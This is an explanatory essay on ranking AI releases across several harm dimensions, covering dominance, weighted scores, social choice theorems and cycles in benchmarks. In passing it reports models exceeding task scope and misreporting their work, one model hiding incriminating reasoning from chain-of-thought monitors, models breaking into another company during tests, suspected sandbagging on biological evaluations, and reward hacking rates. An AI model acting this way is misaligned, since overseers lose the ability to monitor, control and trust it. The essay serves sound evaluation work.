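# Ranking AI deployment options across several harm dimensions without a single score

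## What is being compared when AI releases are ranked by safety?

Before releasing an AI model, developers usually test it for many kinds of harm, such as helping people break into computer systems, taking steps that nobody authorised, and giving dangerous advice to someone who asks for help. Developers and regulators use the results to judge whether one release is safer than another. This is simple if one model does better on every test, but often each model does better on some tests, and it is then unclear what "safer" means.

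In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the public release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on how it reported its work back to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less prone than earlier ones to what Jain called laziness, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Jain said "there's a trade off" between reducing laziness and meeting the bar on scope and reporting.

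An agent's usefulness may conflict with its safety. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to work as an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. When an agent meets an obstacle, such as a password it does not have, it can stop and leave the user with nothing, or persist and perhaps find a way round that the user never allowed. The Wall Street Journal's account, as retold in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), is consistent with this. The model reportedly tended to go beyond the scope of its tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

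Giving up too early is mostly a failure of usefulness, so in this case OpenAI was weighing harm against usefulness more than one harm against another. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, is a clearer example of safety goals conflicting with each other. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was more robust to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse) and to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file the model reads). In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But its "monitorability" had fallen. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of trouble, and GPT-6 Astra was better at keeping incriminating material out of that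 text. OpenAI pointed out that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors.

### Deployment options and harm dimensions

Safety rankings of AI releases compare deployment options rather than models alone. A deployment option is a package that a developer could release, made up of a model, its safeguards, and the way people get access to it. Changing any of these parts can change the harm that follows.

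There is good evidence that the parts around the model affect safety. When Anthropic tested one of its Claude models on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions that the site adds to each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Who gets access matters too. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer a later Astra model with fewer refusals on cybersecurity, but only to a small group it approves separately. The public and that group would use the same model under different conditions, so it makes sense to assess the two arrangements as separate options.

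A safety figure can mislead when it is reported without its test conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended target. OpenAI built the test after models under evaluation broke into another company, Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Customers used Sol with safeguards, so the difference between these figures does not measure how much safer they became with Astra.

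Not releasing anything is also a deployment option, and the one OpenAI chose for GPT-6.1 Astra.

The safety of an option has several harm dimensions, meaning kinds of harm that testers measure separately. For most purposes it is enough to keep three in mind:

- misuse, where a person uses the model to hurt others;
- unauthorised actions, where an agent does something that its user or developer did not permit;
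- harm to users, where the person who relies on the model comes off worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanies the model, has separate headings for jailbreaks, obeying restrictions and health. Other documents divide the risks much more finely. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one area, and cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as others. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, covers 24 risks in seven domains and the severity of each across ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy.

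There is no correct number of dimensions, but at least some are worth keeping apart because the harms they measure have different victims and remedies. A filter that blocks requests for malicious code does not help a user in a mental health crisis, and a developer who saw only a combined score would not know which of these two problems to fix.

### An invented example

Real test reports have gaps, and developers use different tests, so this example is invented to make the reasoning easy to check. A developer has three deployment options, A, B and C, which may be three models or one model with three different sets of safeguards. Lower figures mean greater safety throughout.

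| Harm dimension | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed cyber requests fulfilled | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 agent runs | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful advice per 10,000 conversations | 10 | 15 | 5 |

For simplicity, this comparison assumes that the figures have no measurement error and that all three options would get the same amount of use from the same kinds of people. Without the second assumption, the rates would not be enough to compare the options, because an option with a lower rate can cause more total harm if it is used more. For example, A would produce 3,000 unauthorised actions in one million agent runs, while B would produce 5,000 in five million runs, despite its lower rate.

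The table leaves out the option of not releasing because, without requests, runs or conversations, there are no rates to calculate. That option would cause zero harmful events in every row, so no release could do better on those events alone. The case for a release therefore has to rest on its usefulness or on harm that it prevents, for example because people would otherwise turn to a more dangerous model.

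### Dominance

Almost nobody disputes a comparison in which one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as safe on every dimension and safer on at least one. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the results of options X and Y on dimension i, and lower results are safer, then X dominates Y when xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i and xᵢ < yᵢ for some i. Economists call a move to a dominating option a Pareto improvement. OpenAI used this term in its safety overview when it wrote that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones. That claim covers only those two measures, so it doesn't account for the loss of monitorability.

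In the invented example, no option dominates another, because in every pair each option is safer than the other on at least one dimension. A is safest on cyber requests, followed by B and then C. But B and C are both safer than A on unauthorised actions, and C is safer than B on harmful advice.

Dominance does occur in real data. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, keeps a public record of its safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives these results for three models from November 2026. The two misuse rows show how often a single attempt got past the safeguards. Reward hacking means cheating to complete a task.

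| Measure (lower is safer) | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Reward hacking | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

On these measures GPT-6.2 Astra dominates GPT-6.2 Sol, and both dominate Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Dominance doesn't depend on the size of a gap, so the 0.4 points between the two OpenAI models on biological misuse count as much as the 7 points between Sol and Neon on reward hacking, even though a small measurement error could erase the smaller gap. The leader also changes across Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If Gray Swan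 ran both tests on both models, neither Astra nor Argon dominates the other.

Dominance should become rarer as the number of dimensions grows, because a further test can end one option's dominance over another but cannot restore it once each option is better on some dimension. Suppose that an independent coin toss decided which of two options did better on each dimension. The chance that one of them won on all k dimensions would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is one in four for three dimensions and one in 65,536 for 17. Real results are not independent, since good safety training tends to help on several tests at once, so the true chance is presumably much higher. Even so, a regulator who asks for more thorough testing should expect dominance to settle fewer comparisons.

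### Transitivity, complete orders and partial orders

Transitivity is the property that if A is safer than B, and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Comparisons on a single dimension are transitive because they compare numbers. For example, 2% is less than 4% and 4% is less than 6%, so 2% is less than 6%. Dominance is also transitive. If X is at least as safe as Y on every dimension, and Y is at least as safe as Z on every dimension, then X is at least as safe as Z on every dimension. If either step is a strict improvement on some dimension, X is strictly safer than Z on that dimension. Nobody can prove that "safer overall" is transitive without first specifying how the separate dimensions determine the overall verdict.

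An order is complete if, for any two options, either one ranks above the other or the two are level. A partial order is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. A complete and transitive order is useful in practice because any finite list of options then has a safest member, or several tied for first. A committee can find a safest option by comparing two at a time and keeping the better one, whatever the sequence.

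Dominance gives only a partial order, and in the invented example it ranks none of the pairs. If we add a fourth option, A+, that is the same as A except that it gives harmful advice 9 times per 10,000 conversations instead of 10, then A+ dominates A. But neither A+ nor B dominates the other, and the same is true of A+ and C. Dominance therefore ranks only one of the six pairs among the four options.

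An unranked pair is not the same as a tie, and A+ helps to show why. Suppose someone cannot say whether A or B is safer and concludes that they are equally safe. Since A+ is safer than A, A+ would then have to be safer than B. But A+ gives only one fewer piece of harmful advice than A in 10,000 conversations, which hardly seems enough to settle such a hard comparison. Anyone who still hesitates between A+ and B has a reason to doubt that A and B are equally safe. A and B may be incomparable, which means that neither is safer overall and they are not equally safe either. Or perhaps one is safer and the person does not know which, or "safer overall" is too vague to have an answer here.

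### Knowing an order, knowing differences and knowing ratios

How the figures can be used depends on whether they give an order, differences or ratios. With only an order, we can say that A is safest on cyber requests, followed by B and then C. If differences are also meaningful, we can say that the step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C. If ratios are meaningful too, we can say that C is three times as bad as A. Temperatures in degrees Celsius have meaningful differences but not meaningful ratios. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

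In the invented example, C's success rate of 6% is three times A's 2%, but C may not be three times as harmful. Suppose an attacker can try 15 times, and treat each try as independent with the success rate in the table. The chance of at least one success is then about 26% with A, 46% with B and 60% with C. The order is the same, but the steps between the options, which were equal at 2%, 4% and 6%, are now 20 points and about 15, and C is only a little over twice as bad as A. Whether a single attempt or a run of 15 is closer to the real danger depends on what the attackers are like, which can't be determined from the percentages in the table.

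The same problem is easier to see in severity ratings. The experts in the MIT survey judged severity on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A 4 is worse than a 2, but the labels don't establish that it is twice as bad, or that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. The top category covers, among other things, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms, so anyone who uses such a scale has already judged how very different harms compare.

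Sometimes even the order on one dimension is disputed. For example, thezvi reports mixed results from tests of how much GPT-6.2 Astra could help with biological threats: slightly lower scores than before on some of OpenAI's own tests, large improvements in an evaluation by Sequitur Research, and both gains and losses in one by SecureBio. The blogger suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. This is conjecture, but OpenAI did report more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra.

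Establishing dominance requires only a ranking of the options on each dimension. Any overall verdict on A, B and C requires more, because it involves weighing A's lead on cyber requests against B's lead on unauthorised actions. That takes some view of how large each lead is and how much each kind of harm should count.

Three questions then arise about the verdict. The first is whether comparisons that each look reasonable can form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that no option is safest. The second is whether many small differences can add up to a difference in kind. A developer might loosen A's safeguards so slightly that its rate of fulfilled cyber requests rises by a tenth of a percentage point, which may seem acceptable for a more useful product, but after 40 such changes the rate is 6%, the same as C's. The third is how to treat severe harms. If some of the cyber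 requests that C fulfils could help to shut down a hospital or a power grid, it is unclear whether giving less bad advice should count in C's favour at all, and one may want to set a limit that no total can override. Jain's remark that GPT-6.1 Astra did not "meet the bar" is consistent with such a limit, but equally consistent with an ordinary weighing of gains and losses that came out against release.

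## What goes wrong when the dimensions are combined into one score?

One way to weigh different kinds of harm against each other is to give each a weight and add up the results. For an option X with results x₁ to xₙ on n harm dimensions, the weighted sum is

S(X) = w₁x₁/m₁ + w₂x₂/m₂ + … + wₙxₙ/mₙ

and a lower score means greater safety. Here wᵢ is the weight of dimension i, and dividing by mᵢ puts the dimensions on a common footing. This step is normalisation. Without it, a developer who reported unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs instead of per 1,000 would make that dimension count ten times as much.

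A simple choice for mᵢ is the worst result among the options, so the worst option on each dimension scores 1. For options A, B and C in the invented example, this means dividing cyber requests by 6%, unauthorised actions by 3 and harmful advice by 15.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed cyber requests fulfilled | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Unauthorised actions | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Harmful advice | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
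| Sum with equal weights of 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.700 |

The three options tie under equal weights because each has the values 0.33, 0.67 and 1 in some order, so the ranking here depends entirely on the weights. If cyber requests get a weight of 0.4 and the other two dimensions get 0.3 each, A is the safest with a score of 0.633. Giving the 0.4 to unauthorised actions instead makes B the safest with the same score, and giving it to harmful advice makes C the safest.

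### An option nobody would choose

Suppose the developer adds an option D, which fulfils 12% of disallowed cyber requests, takes 3 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs and gives harmful advice 15 times per 10,000 conversations. A, B and C each dominate D. Adding D should not affect how the other three rank, but it reverses their order.

| Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
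| Score without D | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.700 | |
| Score with D | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Adding D changes the result because it raises the worst cyber rate from 6% to 12%. The weight on cyber requests is still 0.4, but each percentage point now adds 0.033 to the score instead of 0.067. The other two divisors stay the same because D only equals the worst results there. A's lead over C on cyber requests is four percentage points, and its effect on the score falls from 0.267 to 0.133. C's lead over A on the other two dimensions stays at 0.2, so the winner changes from A to C. The switch happens when the worst cyber rate passes 8%, where the three original options all score 0.6.

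Social choice theory, the study of how to combine several rankings into one, has a condition that forbids this, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the ranking of two options depend only on the results of those two. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) applies the condition to any concept with several dimensions. Dividing by the worst value breaks it, since raising D's cyber rate from 7% to 12% would flip the order of A and C while their own results stayed the same. A developer who wanted C to win could add a sufficiently bad option to the comparison. The order could also change by accident, for example if a regulator's list still contained an outdated model.

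Other ways of normalising can also let a new option change the order of the existing ones. One common method sets the best result on each dimension to 0 and the worst to 1, and adding D still reverses the order. Dividing by the best result instead prevents D from changing the scores, but an option that is excellent on one dimension can still change them. For example, adding an option that averaged only 0.5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs would put B first and A last.

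The remedy is to fix the divisors in advance and keep them the same when the options change. But then someone has to choose them, and using 12% instead of 6% halves the effect of cyber requests on the score. A weight of 0.4 therefore means very little without its divisor.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying the results removes the need for divisors. The product is 60 for each of A (2 × 3 × 10), B (4 × 1 × 15) and C (6 × 2 × 5), and 540 for D. Changing the units multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the order stays the same, and adding D doesn't change the other products. Weights are applied as exponents. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the products are 3.66 for A, 3.92 for B and 4.09 for C, so A is safest whether or not D is on the list.

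However, multiplying the scores gives zero whenever one of them is zero. An option could fulfil half of all disallowed cyber requests and take 100 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs, yet get a perfect score of 50 × 100 × 0 = 0 because it never gives harmful advice. Zeros can easily come up, because a test may find no failures. OpenAI's result of 0% for GPT-6 Astra on going beyond its intended target would make the product zero, however bad the other results were.

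When a score multiplies the dimensions together, only proportional changes in each dimension matter, even when none is near zero. Cutting harmful advice from 2 cases to 1 per 10,000 conversations counts exactly as much as cutting it from 200 to 100, although the second change spares a hundred times as many people.

### Ratings that give only an order

Severity ratings, such as those in the MIT survey, usually give only an order. Averaging severity levels from 1 to 5 treats the steps between them as equal. In the standard account of measurement, this means treating an ordinal scale as an interval scale. *On measurement scales* (Philippi, 2021) criticises that account.

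The numbers assigned to the levels of a rating scale can decide which option looks safer. Suppose that, on a five-level scale, one option causes two incidents rated 3, while another causes one rated 1 and one rated 5. Both average 3. If the levels were instead numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the averages would be 100 and about 5,000, and the first option would look far safer. If they were numbered 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages would be 8 and 5.5, and the second would look safer. All three sets of numbers put the levels in the same order, so knowing the order isn't enough to determine which average to trust.

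Philippi argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, and proposes to draw it in terms of what researchers believe. People do seem to know more about severity than the order of its levels, even if they don't know the exact gaps between them. If the top level includes a million deaths, the step from 4 to 5 is surely larger than the step from 1 to 2. If every step is larger than the one below it, that is enough to show that the option with the incident rated 5 is worse, whatever the exact sizes are.

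Ratings of real incidents are unreliable even before anyone averages them. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because their information is incomplete. It concludes that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary and that it's better to rely only on the order of severity. A follow-up, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), uses MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The paper argues that one score cannot represent all this without losing information, and it keeps the direct, indirect and inferred ratings apart in its calculations. However, its final indices measure how concentrated the ratings are, not how much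 harm there was.

Many organisations set priorities with risk matrices, which are grids with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell combines the two bands into one rating, such as "low" or "high". Suppose likelihood is low below 10% and medium from 10% to 50%, and damage is moderate from $1 million to $100 million. A 9% chance of losing $90 million is then a low likelihood of moderate damage, and an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million is a medium likelihood of moderate damage. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, although its expected loss is $121,000 and the first risk's is $8.1 million. Two risks in the same cell can differ even more in expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $1.1 million is in the same cell as the 9% chance of losing $90 million but has less than 1/700 of its expected loss.

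### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A developer may well have success rates for cyber misuse and only severity ratings for harm to users. Whether one can combine such different scales at all is the question that Hedden and Nebel set out to answer. They start from a theorem that follows from work by Anna Khmelnitskaya, for which they give a simpler proof. Suppose that the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and that nobody can compare results across groups. Then no rule can give a complete and transitive ranking of three or more options and also meet all of these conditions:

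- The rule works whatever the results turn out to be.
- Options with the same results on every dimension are equally safe.
- The ranking of two options depends only on their own results.
- An option that is better on every dimension is safer overall.
- Very small changes in the results never overturn a clear verdict.
- The verdict survives any rescaling that the scales allow, with each group rescaled separately.
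- No group of dimensions decides everything while the rest count for nothing.

The conflict is easiest to see with one cyber rate and one severity rating. Suppose two options are equal on severity, and the one with the lower cyber rate is safer overall. If its severity were slightly worse it would still be safer, since very small changes never overturn a clear verdict. But the severity scale gives only an order, so a slight difference and an enormous one carry the same information, and the rule has to treat them alike. The option with the lower cyber rate therefore stays safer however bad its severity gets, and severity no longer counts. (The argument assumes that severity varies continuously and that we know only its order. A five-point scale has no very small differences, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.)

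We can avoid this problem in several ways. If we accept an incomplete ranking, we can rely on dominance, and if we give up transitivity, we can let the majority of dimensions decide. If we drop the condition about small changes, we can give one dimension strict priority. Hedden and Nebel think this is too extreme for many concepts, because the slightest difference on that dimension would then outweigh any difference on the others.

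Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject the condition about rescaling. Halving a number can mean two things. A developer may start to report harmful advice per 5,000 conversations instead of per 10,000, which changes nothing in the world, or it may change the model so that it gives half as much harmful advice. The overall ranking should stay the same after the change of units, but there is no obvious reason why it should stay the same after the real improvement. The usual mathematics uses bare numbers, which are the same in both cases. If we use quantities such as "10 cases per 10,000 conversations" instead, the condition requires the ranking to stay the same after certain real changes in safety, and Hedden and Nebel see no good reason to accept that.

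I find this convincing as a reply to the theorem, but it gives a developer no formula.

 

Hedden and Nebel deliberately recommend no particular method for combining dimensions, and suspect that no single method suits every concept. For weighted sums, their point about units suggests stating each weight per unit of its dimension. The weight "0.4 for cyber requests" is incomplete because it lacks a unit. Written as "0.067 for each percentage point of cyber requests", it is complete, and adding D to the list cannot change it. A severity rating has no unit, so someone would have to give a value to each level.

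### How published safety scores are built

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example of a composite score. Seven reviewers judged nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. The index converts letter grades to numbers, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. This treats the gap between an A and a B as equal to the gap between a D and an F. A company with an A in one domain and an F in another would average the same as a company with two Cs, even if the F were for its preparations against catastrophe.

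The number of indicators in each domain also affects the combined score. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had ten indicators for information sharing and only four each for safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. If the domains count equally, and the indicators count equally within each domain, one indicator of existential safety has two and a half times the influence of one indicator of information sharing, whether or not anyone intended that.

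Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 edition with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, but these scores do not certify how safely individual models perform, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The evidence comes largely from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so a company that publishes little may score worse than an equally careful one that publishes a lot. If one company offered A, B and C, the index would give the company a single grade, which would not help anyone choose between them.

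### Averages and worst cases

An average can also hide how harm is spread within a single dimension. Suppose one model does 1 unit of harm on each of 100 prompts, while another does none on 95 of them and 20 units on each of the other five. Both average 1 unit per prompt, but over each model's worst 5% of prompts, the first averages 1 and the second averages 20.

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) built a score to detect this problem. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, most of which are now well behind the frontier, and had three language models judge the answers for bias, fairness, ethics and reliability of information.

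Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 models, though leaving out any one judge changed the ranking only slightly.

Each answer gets a harm value hᵢ between 0 and 1 on each of the four dimensions, and SHARP combines them as

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

This formula multiplies the safe parts instead of the harmful ones, so a zero on one dimension no longer makes the combined score zero. The paper then takes −log(1 − H), which turns the product into a sum and makes values of H near 1 count very heavily. It reports each model's average on this measure, both overall and over the worst 5% of prompts.

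The abstract claims that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in this worst-case figure, but the paper's results don't bear this out. Here are some of them:

| Model | Average | Worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
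| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Among models with close averages, the worst-case figures differ by at most about 13%, the gap between gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large. Worst-case figures differ twofold only between models whose averages are also far apart. Ranking all 11 models by average and by worst case gives the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. gpt-oss-120b is ahead of DeepSeek-Chat on both measures, although the paper presents them as a pair on which the measures disagree. Checking the worst cases is still worthwhile, as the example with 100 prompts shows, but in this data it would rarely have changed a decision.

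SHARP also has the problems that come with ratings, because it converts scores from 1 to 10 into values from 0 to 1 on the assumption that the steps are equal. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe their results as comparisons between models under one particular test, not as estimates of real harm. They also advise against reading too much into a full ranking and suggest sorting models into tiers instead. On the worst-case measure, they could reliably separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models.

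### The case for a score

These problems don't show that a developer should avoid using a score. A weighted sum with fixed divisors gives each option a number, which makes the ranking transitive and complete, so there is always a safest option or a tie for safest. If every weight is positive, the score also ranks each option below any option that dominates it. D stayed last even in the calculation that reversed the order of A, B and C.

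People who refuse to use a score still have to choose, and their choice implies some view of how the harms compare. A score makes that view explicit enough to criticise. With the original divisors and weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, one percentage point of cyber requests counts as much as two-thirds of an unauthorised action per 1,000 runs, or about 3.3 cases of harmful advice per 10,000 conversations. Someone who works with users in crisis may think that 3.3 is far too high, and can object and recalculate with another figure. When Abhishek and colleagues measure bias, they give a weight of 0.65 to its intensity and 0.35 to the number of groups it affects, and they call this a value judgement that others may reasonably make differently.

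A developer who publishes a score should therefore also publish the results on each dimension, the divisors and the weights. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can then try others and see whether A still comes first.

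## Can comparisons between releases run in a circle?

People who cannot agree on weights may want to do without them. One way is to compare the options two at a time and call one safer if it does better on more dimensions than the other. This rule, pairwise majority, needs no divisors and no values for severity levels, because it uses only the order of the two options on each dimension. It gives these results for the invented example:

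| Comparison | Cyber requests | Unauthorised actions | Harmful advice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (2% against 4%) | B (1 against 3) | A (10 against 15) | A |
| B and C | B (4% against 6%) | B (1 against 2) | C (5 against 15) | B |
| C and A | A (2% against 6%) | C (2 against 3) | C (5 against 10) | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two dimensions to one. Every release in this cycle loses to another, so the rule cannot identify the safest of the three.

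Pairwise majority avoids the fault that let option D reverse the order in a weighted sum. The result for A and C depends only on those two options, so adding D doesn't change it. But D loses to the other three, so adding it doesn't resolve the cycle among them.

### The order of comparison

A committee may not notice a cycle if it compares the options in rounds and keeps the winner each time. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a committee that starts with A and B will keep A and then replace it with C. Whichever pair it starts with, the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of comparisons can choose the result.

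The winner can even be an option that another one dominates. Suppose the committee starts with A+, the version of A that gives slightly less harmful advice, and then brings in C, B and A in that order. C beats A+ on unauthorised actions and harmful advice, B beats C, and A beats B. The committee ends up with A, although A+ was just as safe on two dimensions and safer on the third.

This can happen without a committee, because a developer that compares each new candidate only with the release it would replace is also working in rounds. Each replacement could pass as an improvement, and the last release could still be worse than the first.

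### What counting dimensions ignores

Pairwise majority does not account for how large the gaps are. If A took 300 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs instead of 3, every winner in the table would stay the same.

Some researchers see this as a strength. Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, recommend comparing language systems by how often one beats the other on the same test item, because a few extreme items can swing an average. They argue that anyone who trusts the average when the two methods disagree must believe that the better system does worse on most items. That belief is natural for safety, though it sounds odd for translation or summarisation, which were among the tasks they studied. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, the model that does all its harm on five prompts wins on the other 95, but many people would still rather release the one that does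 a little harm on every prompt.

Peyrard and colleagues re-examined 296 evaluations and found that the choice between averages, medians and counts of wins changed which system ranked best in about 30% of them.

Adding weights to pairwise majority does not remove the cycle when each pair of dimensions outweighs the third. Suppose an option's score in each comparison is the total weight of the dimensions on which it is safer, with 0.4 for cyber requests and 0.3 for each of the others. Then A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats C by 0.7 to 0.3, and C beats A by 0.6 to 0.4. If one dimension has more than half of the total weight, the cycle disappears, but that dimension then decides every comparison in which the options differ on it.

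### Condorcet's paradox

The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785. If three voters rank three candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences run in a circle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The invented example has the same pattern, with cyber requests, unauthorised actions and harmful advice in place of the three voters.

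A cycle occurs only when the dimensions disagree in a particular way. Three dimensions can each rank three options in any of six orders, and only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. If the orders were random and independent, a cycle would occur in about one case in 18.

### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule could avoid cycles without looking at anything beyond the order on each dimension. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this is impossible if the rule must also meet some modest conditions. With harm dimensions in the place of voters, and with at least two dimensions and three options, no rule can meet all of these:

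- Universal domain: the rule gives a verdict whatever order each dimension puts the options in.
- Social ordering: the overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: an option that is safer on every dimension is safer overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on which of them is safer, or whether they are level, on each dimension.
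- Non-dictatorship: there is no single dimension whose verdict always prevails, whatever the others show.

The cycle in the example is the core of the proof. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions and always ranks an option higher if it is safer on both cyber requests and harmful advice, even if it is worse on unauthorised actions. Then A must rank above B. Since the ranking is complete and transitive, C must rank below A or above B, because otherwise B would rank at least as high as A.

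If C is below A, then cyber requests have overridden both other dimensions, since A is safer than C on nothing else. If C is above B, then harmful advice has done the same, since C is safer than B on nothing else. Either way, one dimension has prevailed alone on one pair of options. Independence means that it must prevail on that pair whenever the dimensions line up in the same way, and further steps of the same kind extend its power to every pair. (A similar argument covers rules that don't start by letting those two dimensions outvote the third.)

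Each familiar rule fails at least one of the conditions. Pairwise majority may not give a transitive ranking, and dominance may not give a complete one. Ranking releases only by cyber requests makes that dimension a dictator.

Ranking the options on each dimension and averaging their places fails independence. A, B and C each come first, second and third once, so all three have an average rank of 2. If A+ is added and tied options share the average of their places, C and A+ have an average rank of 2.33, and A and B have 2.67. Adding A+ therefore moves C ahead of A, although neither has changed.

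Mean win rate, a popular method for AI leaderboards, has the same problem. For each option, it calculates the share of other options that it beats on each dimension, then averages these shares across the dimensions. This puts the options in the same order as their average ranks.

A weighted sum with fixed divisors is different because it also uses the size of the gaps. With the original divisors and weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A scored 0.633 and C scored 0.700. If C's cyber rate fell from 6% to 4.5%, its score would fall to 0.6 and it would rank as safer than A, even though the order on cyber requests would still be A, B, C. Arrow's independence condition rules out this reversal because A and C are still in the same order on every dimension. But there is no good reason to rule it out when the rates are meaningful and C really has become safer.

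Arrow's theorem therefore applies only to rules that use orderings alone. It affects developers who have only rank orders or severity levels, but it does not show that safety rankings in general must be arbitrary.

### Cycles in a real benchmark

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles in HELM MMLU, which tests language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. HELM, a project from Stanford, records how fast the models answer and how long their answers are as well as how often they are right. In formal logic, three models had these results:

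| Measure | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Time in seconds (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Length in bytes (lower is better) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search was very broad, so this high count doesn't show that cycles were common within a subject. It covered every set of three measures from a list of six, and every set of three models with complete results on those measures. With 22 models, there are 1,540 sets of three, and a subject counted if just one of them formed a cycle.

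A second analysis gives a better idea of how often a comparison fails. It covered 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures, and checked whether pairwise majority gave a transitive ranking in each subject. It did so in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But four of the six measures in this analysis were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy, and they rarely disagreed. The results for sets of three measures show how much this matters:

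| Measures | Transitive rankings |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

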